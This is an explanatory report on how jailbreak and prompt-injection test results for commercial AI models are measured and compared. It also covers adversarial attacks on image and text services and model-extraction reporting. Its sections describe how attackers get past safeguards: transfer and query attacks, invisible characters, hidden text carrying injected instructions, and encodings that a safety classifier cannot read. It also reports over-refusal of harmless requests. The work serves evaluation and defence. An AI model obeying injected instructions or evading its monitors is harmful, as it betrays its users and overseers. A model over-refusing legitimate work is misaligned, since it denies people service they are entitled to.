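OpenAI's automated attackers searched for new jailbreaks with access to the model's private reasoning and the internal policies of its safeguards, which ordinary customers can't see. This made the test demanding. The attackers found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and OpenAI added mitigations.

The four outside organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much of the model's skill it preserves. A jailbreak that unlocks only a little or leaves the model confused may not count, so the result doesn't show that no jailbreak worked. OpenAI also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't use the result to calculate an upper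 limit on the success rate.

OpenAI reports using about 200,000 hours of computing time, on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, for part of its own search on Astra, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure is a partial count, and the newer attackers use computing power more efficiently, so the lower number doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less thoroughly. Customers need to know what the search found, which computing time doesn't measure.

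### Prompt injection depends on who attacks

The 0.21% and 8.5% figures both concern indirect prompt injection, the kind that an insurer might find in a repair invoice. OpenAI's internal test used GPT-Red, which the company also uses to train its models to resist attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Astra's predecessor failed on 3.77% of these attacks, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%.

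For the external test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from public contests in early 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such contest in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The attacks were instructions embedded in material that an agent reads while coding or using a computer, with goals such as stealing data or moving money. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 27% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, about three times Astra's 8.5%.

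The tests count results differently, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model trained against GPT-Red may well improve more against GPT-Red than against other people's attacks. The threefold gain seems the safer guide for a buyer worried about attacks from strangers.

Changing the attacker can alter the result even when the model and the scenarios stay the same. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. To a vendor that relied on the human testers, the same model would have looked much safer.

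### What a success rate implies

If a tester tries an attack 300 times, the attempts are independent, and the true success rate is *p*, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for *n* attempts. So 300 failed attempts with no successes support a claim of "under 1%", and a claim of "under 0.1%" would need about 3,000.

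A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At Astra's internal rate of 0.21%, a fraudster who sent the insurer 100 doctored invoices would have a 19% chance of getting at least one past the model. This is one reason rate limits and account checks matter.

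The meaning of a published attack success rate depends on what the vendor counted. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and the earlier Opus 4.8 had scored 2.09%. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of beating a typical scenario. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the attacker's chance is 0.41%. A buyer needs to know which one Anthropic counted before using the figure.

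Real attempts aren't independent. When Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, operated a computer, prompt injection worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, according to the blog Superalign, which cites Anthropic's system card. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of success would have been 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The scenarios probably differed in difficulty, since some attacks succeeded quickly while about a fifth of the scenarios resisted all 200 attempts.

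A determined attacker breaks the assumption in the other direction, learning from each refusal, dropping what failed and building on what nearly worked, so the hundredth attempt may be far more dangerous than the first. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or pass it on, and its success rate may stay close to 100% until the vendor fixes the flaw. Poor testing causes a similar problem. If a tester sends 300 rewordings of one idea, a model that detects the idea will refuse them all, and the tester learns little more than from a single attempt. The 3/*n* rule therefore gives a bound only for attacks like those in the test.

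### Which figures can be compared

Gray Swan's tests are the closest thing vendors have to a shared measure. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. OpenAI reported a rate of 8.5% in September. To rank the two models, a buyer would need results on the same version of the attacks, with the same number of attempts and with safeguards either on for both or off for both.

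Internal figures are much harder to compare. Anthropic's 0.41% comes from coding scenarios with up to 200 attempts each, while OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over GPT-Red's attacks. Neither company has shown how its model would do on the other's test.

Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what the three largest vendors disclosed. Only Anthropic had published results for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200, and results with safeguards on and off. Comparing results with and without safeguards separates the model's own resistance from that of the layers around it. For Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker with that many tries would still succeed more often than not. OpenAI has since partly caught up by publishing Gray Swan results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

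Google's statements on prompt injection have tended to be less specific. Google (2025) stated that training on attacks had "significantly enhanced" the defences of Gemini 2.5, and listed other layers of defence, including classifiers, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper with the technical details. For its frontier models, Google DeepMind refers readers to safety reports for full evaluation results and to model cards for summaries. A buyer would need to check Google's figures in the same way as the others before comparing them with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

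Comparing one vendor's models over time is easier, but vendors replace their tests. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning scores were too close to perfect to tell models apart. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.910 out of 1 on the part that covers function calls, where the model operates other software, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust. That is a 9% failure rate in the area where an injected instruction can do the most damage. The replacement test may well be better, but without the old scores customers can't check whether that weakness remains.

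Newer models don't always resist attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed the Astra card by eleven weeks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen jailbreak resistance get worse and responded by adjusting both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated. A customer who moved to the new version couldn't assume the 91.5% figure still applied.

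To repeat one of these tests, an outsider would need:

- the attack prompts, or access to the attacker model with its instructions and budget
- the exact model version and settings, and a list of the safeguards that were running
- the grader, its instructions and its error rate
- the number of scenarios and attempts, with the raw count of successes

Publishing the prompts would make them available to attackers and let vendors train on the test. A vendor could instead give the prompts to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing only the counts and settings carries much less risk and would still let readers calculate the bounds themselves.

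### The cost to honest users

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra and its safeguards on biology requests that a safe model should refuse and on harmless ones that it should answer. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

Even with percentages as good as those, a system can block many more honest customers than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose a laboratory supplier's assistant receives 10,000 biology questions a month, ten of them from people with bad intentions. At SecureBio's rates, the system would stop about eight of the ten and turn away about 470 honest customers. The number of honest customers turned away could be much lower, because everyday questions may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test, but most of the people blocked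 would probably still be honest.

Safeguards most hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Security staff, for example, often write a small working exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. The standard safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work, whoever asks for it, and honest specialists have to apply for access.

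Vendors are often less precise about how their safeguards affect legitimate users. OpenAI stated that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than before and can create friction for harmless users, but "potentially harmful" activity may include some of those users' work. Anthropic sends Fable 5's riskier queries to a weaker model. Data Science Dojo relays Anthropic's claim that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that doesn't separate attackers from honest users. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI similarly warns that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

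### Threat reports and model extraction

Vendors also report on attacks by real users. These reports can reveal methods that no test designer had thought of, and they show that the vendor's detection works at least some of the time.

Vendors now also report on model extraction. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced on its *Security* page the disruption of "a coordinated model-distillation campaign". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it amounts to model extraction when the other model's developer hasn't agreed to it. In November OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

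Threat reports often include a count of banned accounts, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many abusive accounts the vendor missed. A vendor that bans a thousand accounts may have caught 90% of about 1,100 abusive accounts, or 1% of 100,000. If the count doubles the next year, abuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the vendor may have started banning accounts for less serious violations.

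Accounts don't match users one to one either. One extractor may open hundreds of accounts, and a reseller may serve thousands of customers through a single account. OpenAI lets API customers tag requests with an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole account. A customer that doesn't use the identifier is more likely to lose service because of someone else's abuse. OpenAI may also respond to suspicious behaviour with extra monitoring or tighter restrictions, which a count of bans leaves out.

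A vendor could estimate how much abuse it misses. It could have testers run mock extraction campaigns from ordinary accounts, then publish the share that its staff catch. It could also compare the results of two separate detection methods, as ecologists compare two samples to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose automated monitoring finds 200 abusive accounts, human investigators find 100, and 40 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 40% of the accounts that investigators found. If it also found 40% of all abusive accounts, there would be about 500 in total. The two methods together found 260, so about 240 would remain undetected. If both methods look for the same signs, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

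For extraction, the timing of the ban matters as much as the number of accounts banned, because a ban can't recover answers that a rival has already copied. If the vendor bans the accounts after a thousand queries, the rival has probably gained little, but after ten million it may already have what it needs. The vendor could describe both campaigns as disrupted, so a useful report would give the number of queries answered before the ban.

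## Attack tests on commercial image services

Vendors publish few figures on how their services handle altered photographs, so customers have to rely largely on outside researchers, who altered pictures, sent them to commercial services and recorded the labels returned. In tests published between 2017 and 2022, attack success rates ranged from 2% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from how heavily each team altered its pictures and what it counted as a success. The services have changed since, so these results describe their past performance.

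### Repeated querying

An attacker who can't see inside a model can still learn from its answers by querying it repeatedly. The attacker sends many slightly different versions of a picture and watches how the scores change. With enough answers, the attacker can work out which changes push the model towards a wrong label.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used this method on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels what a picture contains. They altered a picture of guns until the service stopped recognising the guns, and Morris (2017), in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, reported that the new label was "helicopter". They also altered a picture of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog". The second result is harder because the attacker has to produce one chosen error (a targeted attack) rather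 than any error (an untargeted attack).

The altered picture of the skiers only partly fooled the service. In the version published the next year, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), the picture scores 91% for "dog", but also 84% for "snow" and 67% for "winter". Software that used only the top label would have labeled the skiers as a dog, though the full list still included correct labels for the scene.

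For Google's service, the researchers gave two demonstrations and no success rate. The 95.5% success rate sometimes quoted from this work, with an average of 104,342 queries per picture, comes from a public model that they ran themselves. That many queries would have cost about $245 at the $2.40 per thousand that Clarifai, another image service, charged at the time. At one query a second they would have taken 29 hours, so a rate limit would have been an obstacle.

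Later methods needed fewer queries and less skill. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) also demonstrated its method on Google Cloud Vision, and the program was under 20 lines long.

### Transfer from a substitute model

The other method avoids most of the queries. The attacker adjusts a publicly downloadable model to give roughly the same labels as the commercial service, then uses this substitute to find changes to a picture that cause errors. The attacker then sends the altered picture to the real service, hoping it will cause the same error there.

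In *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, Goodman (2020) tested whether images altered to fool one model would also fool image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The test used 100 pictures of cats, with two queries per picture. The paper gives the success rate as "over 90%" in one place and "almost 90%" in another.

Keeping the model secret didn't prevent this, because the attacker didn't need it. Image models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, such as the shape of an eye or an ear. Goodman also assumed that many commercial services had started from the same few public networks. A change that destroys those features for the public model will therefore often destroy them for the hidden one too. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues,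 2020) concludes that keeping a model in the cloud can give "a (false) sense of security".

Transfer also gets around rate limits and log reviews, since the vendor sees only two ordinary-looking requests.

Secrecy still helped against targeted attacks. In an earlier test on Clarifai, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, only 18% of the images made using substitute models received the wrong label the attacker had chosen. An attacker also needs a substitute that does a similar job, and Goodman noted that there weren't enough open models for recognising pornography or violence. That shortage has probably eased as more models have become free to download.

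*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined two approaches, using 20 substitute models at once and the service's answers to guide each new attempt. On 100 pictures that Google Cloud Vision had labelled correctly, the attack changed the top label 91% of the time, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture, compared with eight for an earlier method. The changes to the pictures were small, at most 12 steps on a colour scale that normally has 255.

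### Filters for forbidden pictures

Websites use some image services to block pornographic or violent uploads. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested such filters from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba, along with filters that flag pictures of politicians. They report in their summary that attacks using simple image processing succeeded about 100% of the time. A more careful method, which uses software to find the main subject of a picture (segmentation) and concentrates the changes there, succeeded over 90% of the time.

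Both headline figures are best cases. The 100% figure for image processing is for the strongest technique on each filter, and the researchers increased some distortions until the picture got through. Moderate random noise got past Baidu's pornography filter only 2% of the time and its politician filter 76% of the time. For the segmentation-based attacks, the paper gives 27 results for different combinations of attack and filter. Four are above 90%, nine are below 50%, and the lowest is 8%.

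Each successful careful attack took at most 2,820 queries and would have cost less than $2 at the vendors' list prices. The researchers paid nothing because they stayed within the free allowances. Amazon's allowance of 5,000 queries a month was too small for the two attacks that needed many queries, so the blanks for Amazon in the results don't show that its filter resisted them.

Google's filter returned a word such as "LIKELY", while others returned a number. Withholding the number ruled out one of the attacks, but another still got 75% of violent pictures and 78% of pornographic ones past the filter. This result is consistent with OWASP's warning about hiding scores.

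Li and colleagues collected 100 pictures of each kind but attacked only those that the filter had already flagged. Google's filter rated just 30 of the 100 violent pictures as likely or very likely to be violent, so the 100% success rate for that group means 30 out of 30. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, this supports a true success rate above about 90% for similar pictures. The other 70 may matter more to a website owner, because the filter didn't flag them even before any alteration.

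### Changes that anyone could make

Some of the tests required no knowledge of machine learning. In April 2017, a University of Washington team defeated Google Cloud Vision by adding noise to pictures, according to *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis* (2017), an announcement from the university's electrical and computer engineering department.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, extended this to four services. They added noise to pictures of cats, rotated them or reduced them to one colour. The noise attack succeeded about 100% of the time on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai and about half the time on Amazon. Goodman and Wei guessed that Amazon cleaned up pictures before its model processed them, but they couldn't check this. Both worked at Baidu, which sells competing services, and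 they didn't test Baidu's own service.

A person would notice most of these changes. That doesn't matter to someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, since viewers only have to recognise what the picture shows. It matters more in the insurance example, because the claimant's speckled or upside-down photograph of a car door would look odd to any employee who opened it.

Borkar and Chen (2021), in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, used free online tools to lay pale, see-through patches over pictures of weapons. They adjusted the effect until the service failed but a person could still recognise the weapon. This took two to five queries on average. The attack succeeded on 52% of pictures for Microsoft's Azure, 36% for Google, 9% for Sightengine and 2% for PicPurify.

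Borkar and Chen suggest that Sightengine and PicPurify did better because they specialise in detecting weapons, while Azure and Google label objects of every kind. That is plausible, and it would be good news for an insurer choosing a service built only to assess car damage. But the paper reports only 50 altered pictures per service. The eight-picture gap between Azure and Google could be chance, and PicPurify's 2% is a single picture. Sightengine's 9% can't be exact, because 9% of 50 is 4.5.

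In the same paper, Borkar and Chen tested an attack in the opposite direction by hiding faint text in 40 pictures. In 90% of them, Google's text-reading service found words that people in a hurry missed. Their example is a cheque with a second amount that only the scanner reads. Faint text in an invoice could carry a prompt injection in the same way.

### What each team counted as success

| Test | Services | Pictures | Queries per picture | What counted as success | Result |
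|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2017 | Google | Two demonstrations | Not reported for Google | A chosen wrong label, or no gun-related label | Both worked |
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Alibaba | 30 to 95 per filter | Up to 2,820 | A flagged picture passes as normal | 100% for image processing, 8% to 100% for segmentation-based changes |
| Goodman and Wei, 2019 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Clarifai | 100 | No search needed | The top label isn't "cat" | About 100% for noise, but about 50% on Amazon |
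| Goodman, 2020 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Clarifai | 100 | 2 | The top label isn't "cat" | About 90% |
| Borkar and Chen, 2021 | Microsoft, Google, Sightengine, PicPurify | 50 per service | 2 to 5 on average | The service misses or mislabels the weapon | 52%, 36%, 9% and 2% |
| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, 2022 | Google | 100 | 2.9 on average | The top label changes to any other | 91% |

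The 36% and 91% for Google are therefore not evidence that its service got worse between 2021 and 2022. The 2022 test would have counted a change from "dog" to "mammal" as a success, even though both labels are correct. Ilyas and colleagues were stricter and did not count changes between labels with similar meanings.

A test also needs to separate the attack's effect from ordinary mistakes. Audits of face analysis measure errors on unaltered photographs, but an attack test should count only the additional errors the attack causes. Microsoft's service mislabelled 42 of Goodman's 100 unaltered cat pictures, and Goodman seems to have kept those pictures in the count. Suppose the service then mislabelled 90 of the altered pictures. If those included the original 42, the attack changed the outcome for 48 of the other 58, or 83%. The attack would still be serious, but a reported success rate of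 90% would overstate its effect.

Most of these successes were untargeted. That is enough for someone trying to get a picture past a filter, who only needs the result "normal". But the insurance claimant needs a higher damage score, and a random error could just as easily lower the payment, so the success rates for untargeted attacks probably overstate the claimant's chances.

Li and colleagues also shrank the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and saved them in a lossless format, because they had found that ordinary JPEG compression interferes with some attacks. An insurer's website that resizes and compresses every upload may therefore remove some of the smallest changes, even if nobody planned it as a safeguard, but heavier changes would survive.

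### What the vendors did

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the five companies whose services they had tested and received what they call "very active and positive acknowledgements". They don't quote the replies or name a fix by any of the companies. Neither Goodman's 2020 paper on transfer nor Borkar and Chen's paper mentions telling the vendors. Morris wrote in 2017 that Google and other large companies were working on such attacks, but did not quote Google. Engstrom told IEEE Spectrum that there had been no notable incidents yet.

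Researchers have suggested two defences, both of which work best against changes the vendor has anticipated. Li and colleagues tried cleaning altered pictures with standard noise filters before uploading them. One filter cut the success of an attack on pornography-detection services to below 5%, but it reduced another attack's success by only about 10%, and the filters made the services somewhat less accurate overall. Goodman, Hao and colleagues recommend training models on altered pictures. In their small test, such training and filtering raised the share of speckled pictures that a model read correctly from 50% to 95%.

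Google has replaced these models at least once. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list a new default labelling model in December 2020 and another announced in August 2024. They also list new models for SafeSearch, the filter for explicit pictures, in February 2020 and December 2024. The notes describe the newer models as improvements in quality and do not mention altered pictures. If Google kept to its published schedule, it has retired every labelling model that these researchers attacked.

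The 2022 test probably ran on the model that Google had introduced in December 2020, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. So that replacement doesn't seem to have solved the problem. It is unclear whether the 2024 model did.

For 90 days after announcing its 2024 labelling model, Google offered the old and new versions side by side, so a researcher could easily have compared their resistance to attack by sending both the same altered pictures. A fair test would also need fresh attacks on the new model, because pictures designed to fool the old one may fail for reasons unrelated to better protection.

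### Multimodal models

For this work, many customers now use multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text. An insurer can ask one to describe the damage in a photograph and estimate the repair cost. None of the six tests in the table covers such a model, and the newest is four years old, so the insurer can't learn from them how often a retouched photograph would raise the estimate.

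A model that replies in sentences gives an attacker no score to follow, which should make attacks that rely on repeated queries harder. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked their own copy of a public model using only its top label, the median attack took 2.7 million queries. Transfer attacks don't need scores, however. Their success depends on how similar the hidden model is to models anyone can download, which an outsider usually can't tell. Multimodal models are also vulnerable to prompt injection through text in an image.

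An insurer could get a more useful answer by testing its own service. It could take a few hundred photographs from settled claims, have a tester alter them, and submit both versions through the website that claimants use. The test should record the change in the estimated payment, because a wrong label that leaves the payment unchanged costs the insurer nothing.

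## Attack tests on commercial language services

Text was long harder to attack than pictures because people notice a changed word more easily than a few changed pixels. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by using changes that a reader can't see. Computers store text as numbers, and two different series of numbers can look identical on a screen, so the text a language model processes can change while the text a person sees stays the same.

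### Invisible changes and the vendors' response

Boucher and colleagues attacked three commercial services through their ordinary APIs: Google Translate, Microsoft's Azure translation service, and Perspective, Google's filter for toxic comments. They altered 20 sentences for each translator, because the queries cost money, and 50 for Perspective. Each sentence received up to five invisible changes. The services generally did worse as the number of changes grew. The paper plots this decline but gives no single success rate, and 20 sentences would be too few to estimate one precisely. In one of its examples, a toxicity model's rating of an insult dropped from 96.8% to 8.2%, though the insult looked the same on screen.

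As with pictures, the attacks transferred between services: sentences altered to confuse Google's translator also confused Microsoft's, and the reverse.

The team ran larger tests on free, downloadable models. One of these, from Facebook, classifies two sentences as agreeing, contradicting each other or neither. With five changes, the attackers got the answer they wanted up to 80% of the time, compared with about 33% with no changes. Hiding the model's scores, which OWASP suggests as a partial defence, made almost no difference here, as the attackers still succeeded 79.6% of the time when the model returned only its answer.

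Before publishing, the researchers told four suppliers of large language systems about the flaw. Only Google had acted by the time they gave a talk about it the following year, according to *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, their post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. They later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. The researchers had also told 19 suppliers of programming tools about a related flaw, and most of the affected developers acted, some after prodding. They suggest several reasons for the difference, including the cost and delay of rebuilding a large model and the lack of press interest in attacks on machine learning.

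Cost can't be the whole explanation, because one defence doesn't require rebuilding the model. Boucher and colleagues turned each altered text into a picture and used software to read the words from it, much as a person would. On a Facebook translation model, this stopped all attacks of three kinds and most of a fourth. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%, which a vendor might not accept for every customer.

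Criminals had used the same idea before academics did. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a separate study of commercial text services, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that used invisible characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's Office 365. *Invisible Threats* (2023) lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the companies whose text tools such characters can affect. In *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), Boucher, Pajola and colleagues extended the attack to search engines and urged their operators to fix the vulnerability.

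*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that two kinds of invisible change to text survive delivery by text message and look normal on both Android phones and iPhones. Attackers can therefore still deliver such text, but this doesn't show whether today's Google Translate or Perspective would misread it. An insurer that automatically translates or sorts claimants' letters risks its software reading a letter differently from its staff.

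A similar gap can exist between a language model and the safety classifier that monitors it. If the model can process a language or an encoding that the classifier can't, the classifier may miss a forbidden conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives this as a reason a more capable model can be easier to attack.

### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute often measures a system's protection by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that extracted answers about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would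 need far longer.

This is good evidence that the best safeguards improved, but it covers only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. They may come from different companies, so the roughly fortyfold increase isn't a rate of progress for the industry. Seven hours is only about one working day for a specialist, and once found, the jailbreak for the second system worked about as well as the one for the first.

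The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. These jailbreaks drew out forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute says it works with developers to find and fix such flaws. Until the end of 2025, it had shared its results mostly with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Customers therefore usually couldn't learn which flaws a vendor had fixed, or when.

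Progress has been much slower outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies says that a jailbreak took about five hours of effort for biological requests but ten minutes for other topics. Some classifiers cover only one subject, so an insurer can't assume that a chatbot that refuses to give the recipe for a pathogen will also refuse to write a threatening letter to a claimant.

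More capable models are not necessarily better protected. The institute tested models with attacks from its public Agent Security Challenge, a competition in which people tried to make AI agents break rules, and compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of scientific knowledge. Test scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

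### FAR.AI's test of four models

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit in California, published a comparison that names the products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) through the companies' own APIs, so the test included whatever safeguards each company ran there.

The test used 1,500 jailbreaks made from 67 building blocks, most of which came from research papers, public code and online forums. Software combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 of the jailbreaks, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The jailbreaks contained forbidden requests about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

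The first round tried every jailbreak on 40 requests, or 60,000 combinations per model. Jailbreaks that worked on at least half of the requests in a subject went on to a second round with new requests, and those that passed were then tested on all 72 requests in that subject. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-designed jailbreaks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
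|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 lower bound comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for pricing an attack. By these estimates, Grok was at least 240 times cheaper to break than Fable 5 or Sol.

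The counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. An automated grader decided whether each answer helped the attacker. People checked 600 answers and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. A jailbreak therefore has to work on well over 75% of requests to score 75%. Gemini and Grok also ran at their highest reasoning settings, which usually makes models harder to jailbreak.

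FAR.AI tests models before release for several developers, including companies it ranks. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its account of its own work, describes a test of GPT-5 with OpenAI. The testers found GPT-5's safeguards against weapons requests stronger than those of o3 and other earlier models. OpenAI may therefore have had more practice against FAR.AI's methods than a company that hadn't worked with it. Still, the security company F5 produced a ranking that was similar at the top and bottom. In its monthly bulletin *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), Fable 5 entered the security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

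In May, FAR.AI had found even weaker protection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had released the new model without fixing a known vulnerability. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the forbidden requests for the four-model test.

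### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A vendor can train its model on jailbreaks it has seen or block their exact wording, so Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they used. Tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks also don't simulate a determined attacker, who learns from the model's refusals.

The choice of attacks greatly affected the results for Gemini. Only 1.8% of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. Both sets used the same building blocks against the same model, so the difference comes from the expert's experience of which combinations tend to work. A vendor that published only the first figure would have made Gemini look about 25 times more resistant than the second figure suggests.

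Even the expert's jailbreaks were not adaptive, because the tester hadn't tuned them to any of the four models. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which need a long series of queries against each model and would have cost too much across so many jailbreaks and requests. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop working. An adaptive test would therefore be most likely to change the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol.

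Five days after FAR.AI announced its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-wrote its leaderboard report. The finding is compatible with Sol's earlier result of no successful jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, that result suggests that fewer than 0.2% of jailbreaks like those in the test would work on Sol, but an attacker needs only one, and it can be of a different kind.

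A test for universal jailbreaks can also miss narrow ones. An alleged jailbreak that worked only for certain hacking requests led the US government to cut off access to Fable 5 in June. Under FAR.AI's rules, such a jailbreak would count only if it worked on three-quarters of the hacking requests.

### One model, four results

OpenAI has published its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it possible to compare inside and outside tests of one product.

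| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards around the model | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts | Off | Prompts that the model refused | 59% for hacking, 5.8% for one category of biology |
| SecureBio's biology requests, reported by OpenAI | On | Requests that the system should refuse and did | 66.2% |
| FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks | Those on OpenAI's API | Jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of requests in a subject | None |
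| Jailbreak reported by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Not stated | A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks | At least one |

OpenAI's own figures make its product look much worse than FAR.AI's figures do. OpenAI tested the model without its live classifiers, using prompts aimed at earlier GPT models, while FAR.AI had to get past the classifiers with jailbreaks that it hadn't designed for any one company.

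The two tests also count partial success differently. If a jailbreak works on half of all hacking requests, half of the prompts that use it would count against the model in a test like OpenAI's. FAR.AI's test would not count the jailbreak at all, because its success rate is below 75%.

SecureBio's result is harder to reconcile with FAR.AI's. Sol answered about a third of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, even with its safeguards on. The choice of requests probably explains part of the difference. FAR.AI looked for requests with almost no legitimate use, and a request closer to ordinary laboratory work is harder for a classifier to judge. A pharmaceutical company choosing a model would learn more from SecureBio's test, and a government worried about terrorism might care more about FAR.AI's.

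The insurer can't learn from any of the four results how Sol handles a doctored invoice, because FAR.AI sent its prompts as chat messages and didn't test agents that read documents or use tools. Timm and colleagues argue that a company with weak protection against weapons requests is probably weak elsewhere too, because developers have put most of their effort into blocking those requests. A bad result in this test is therefore a useful warning to other customers, but a good result is much weaker evidence of protection elsewhere, since the developer may have worked only on the subjects tested.

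### What the companies replied

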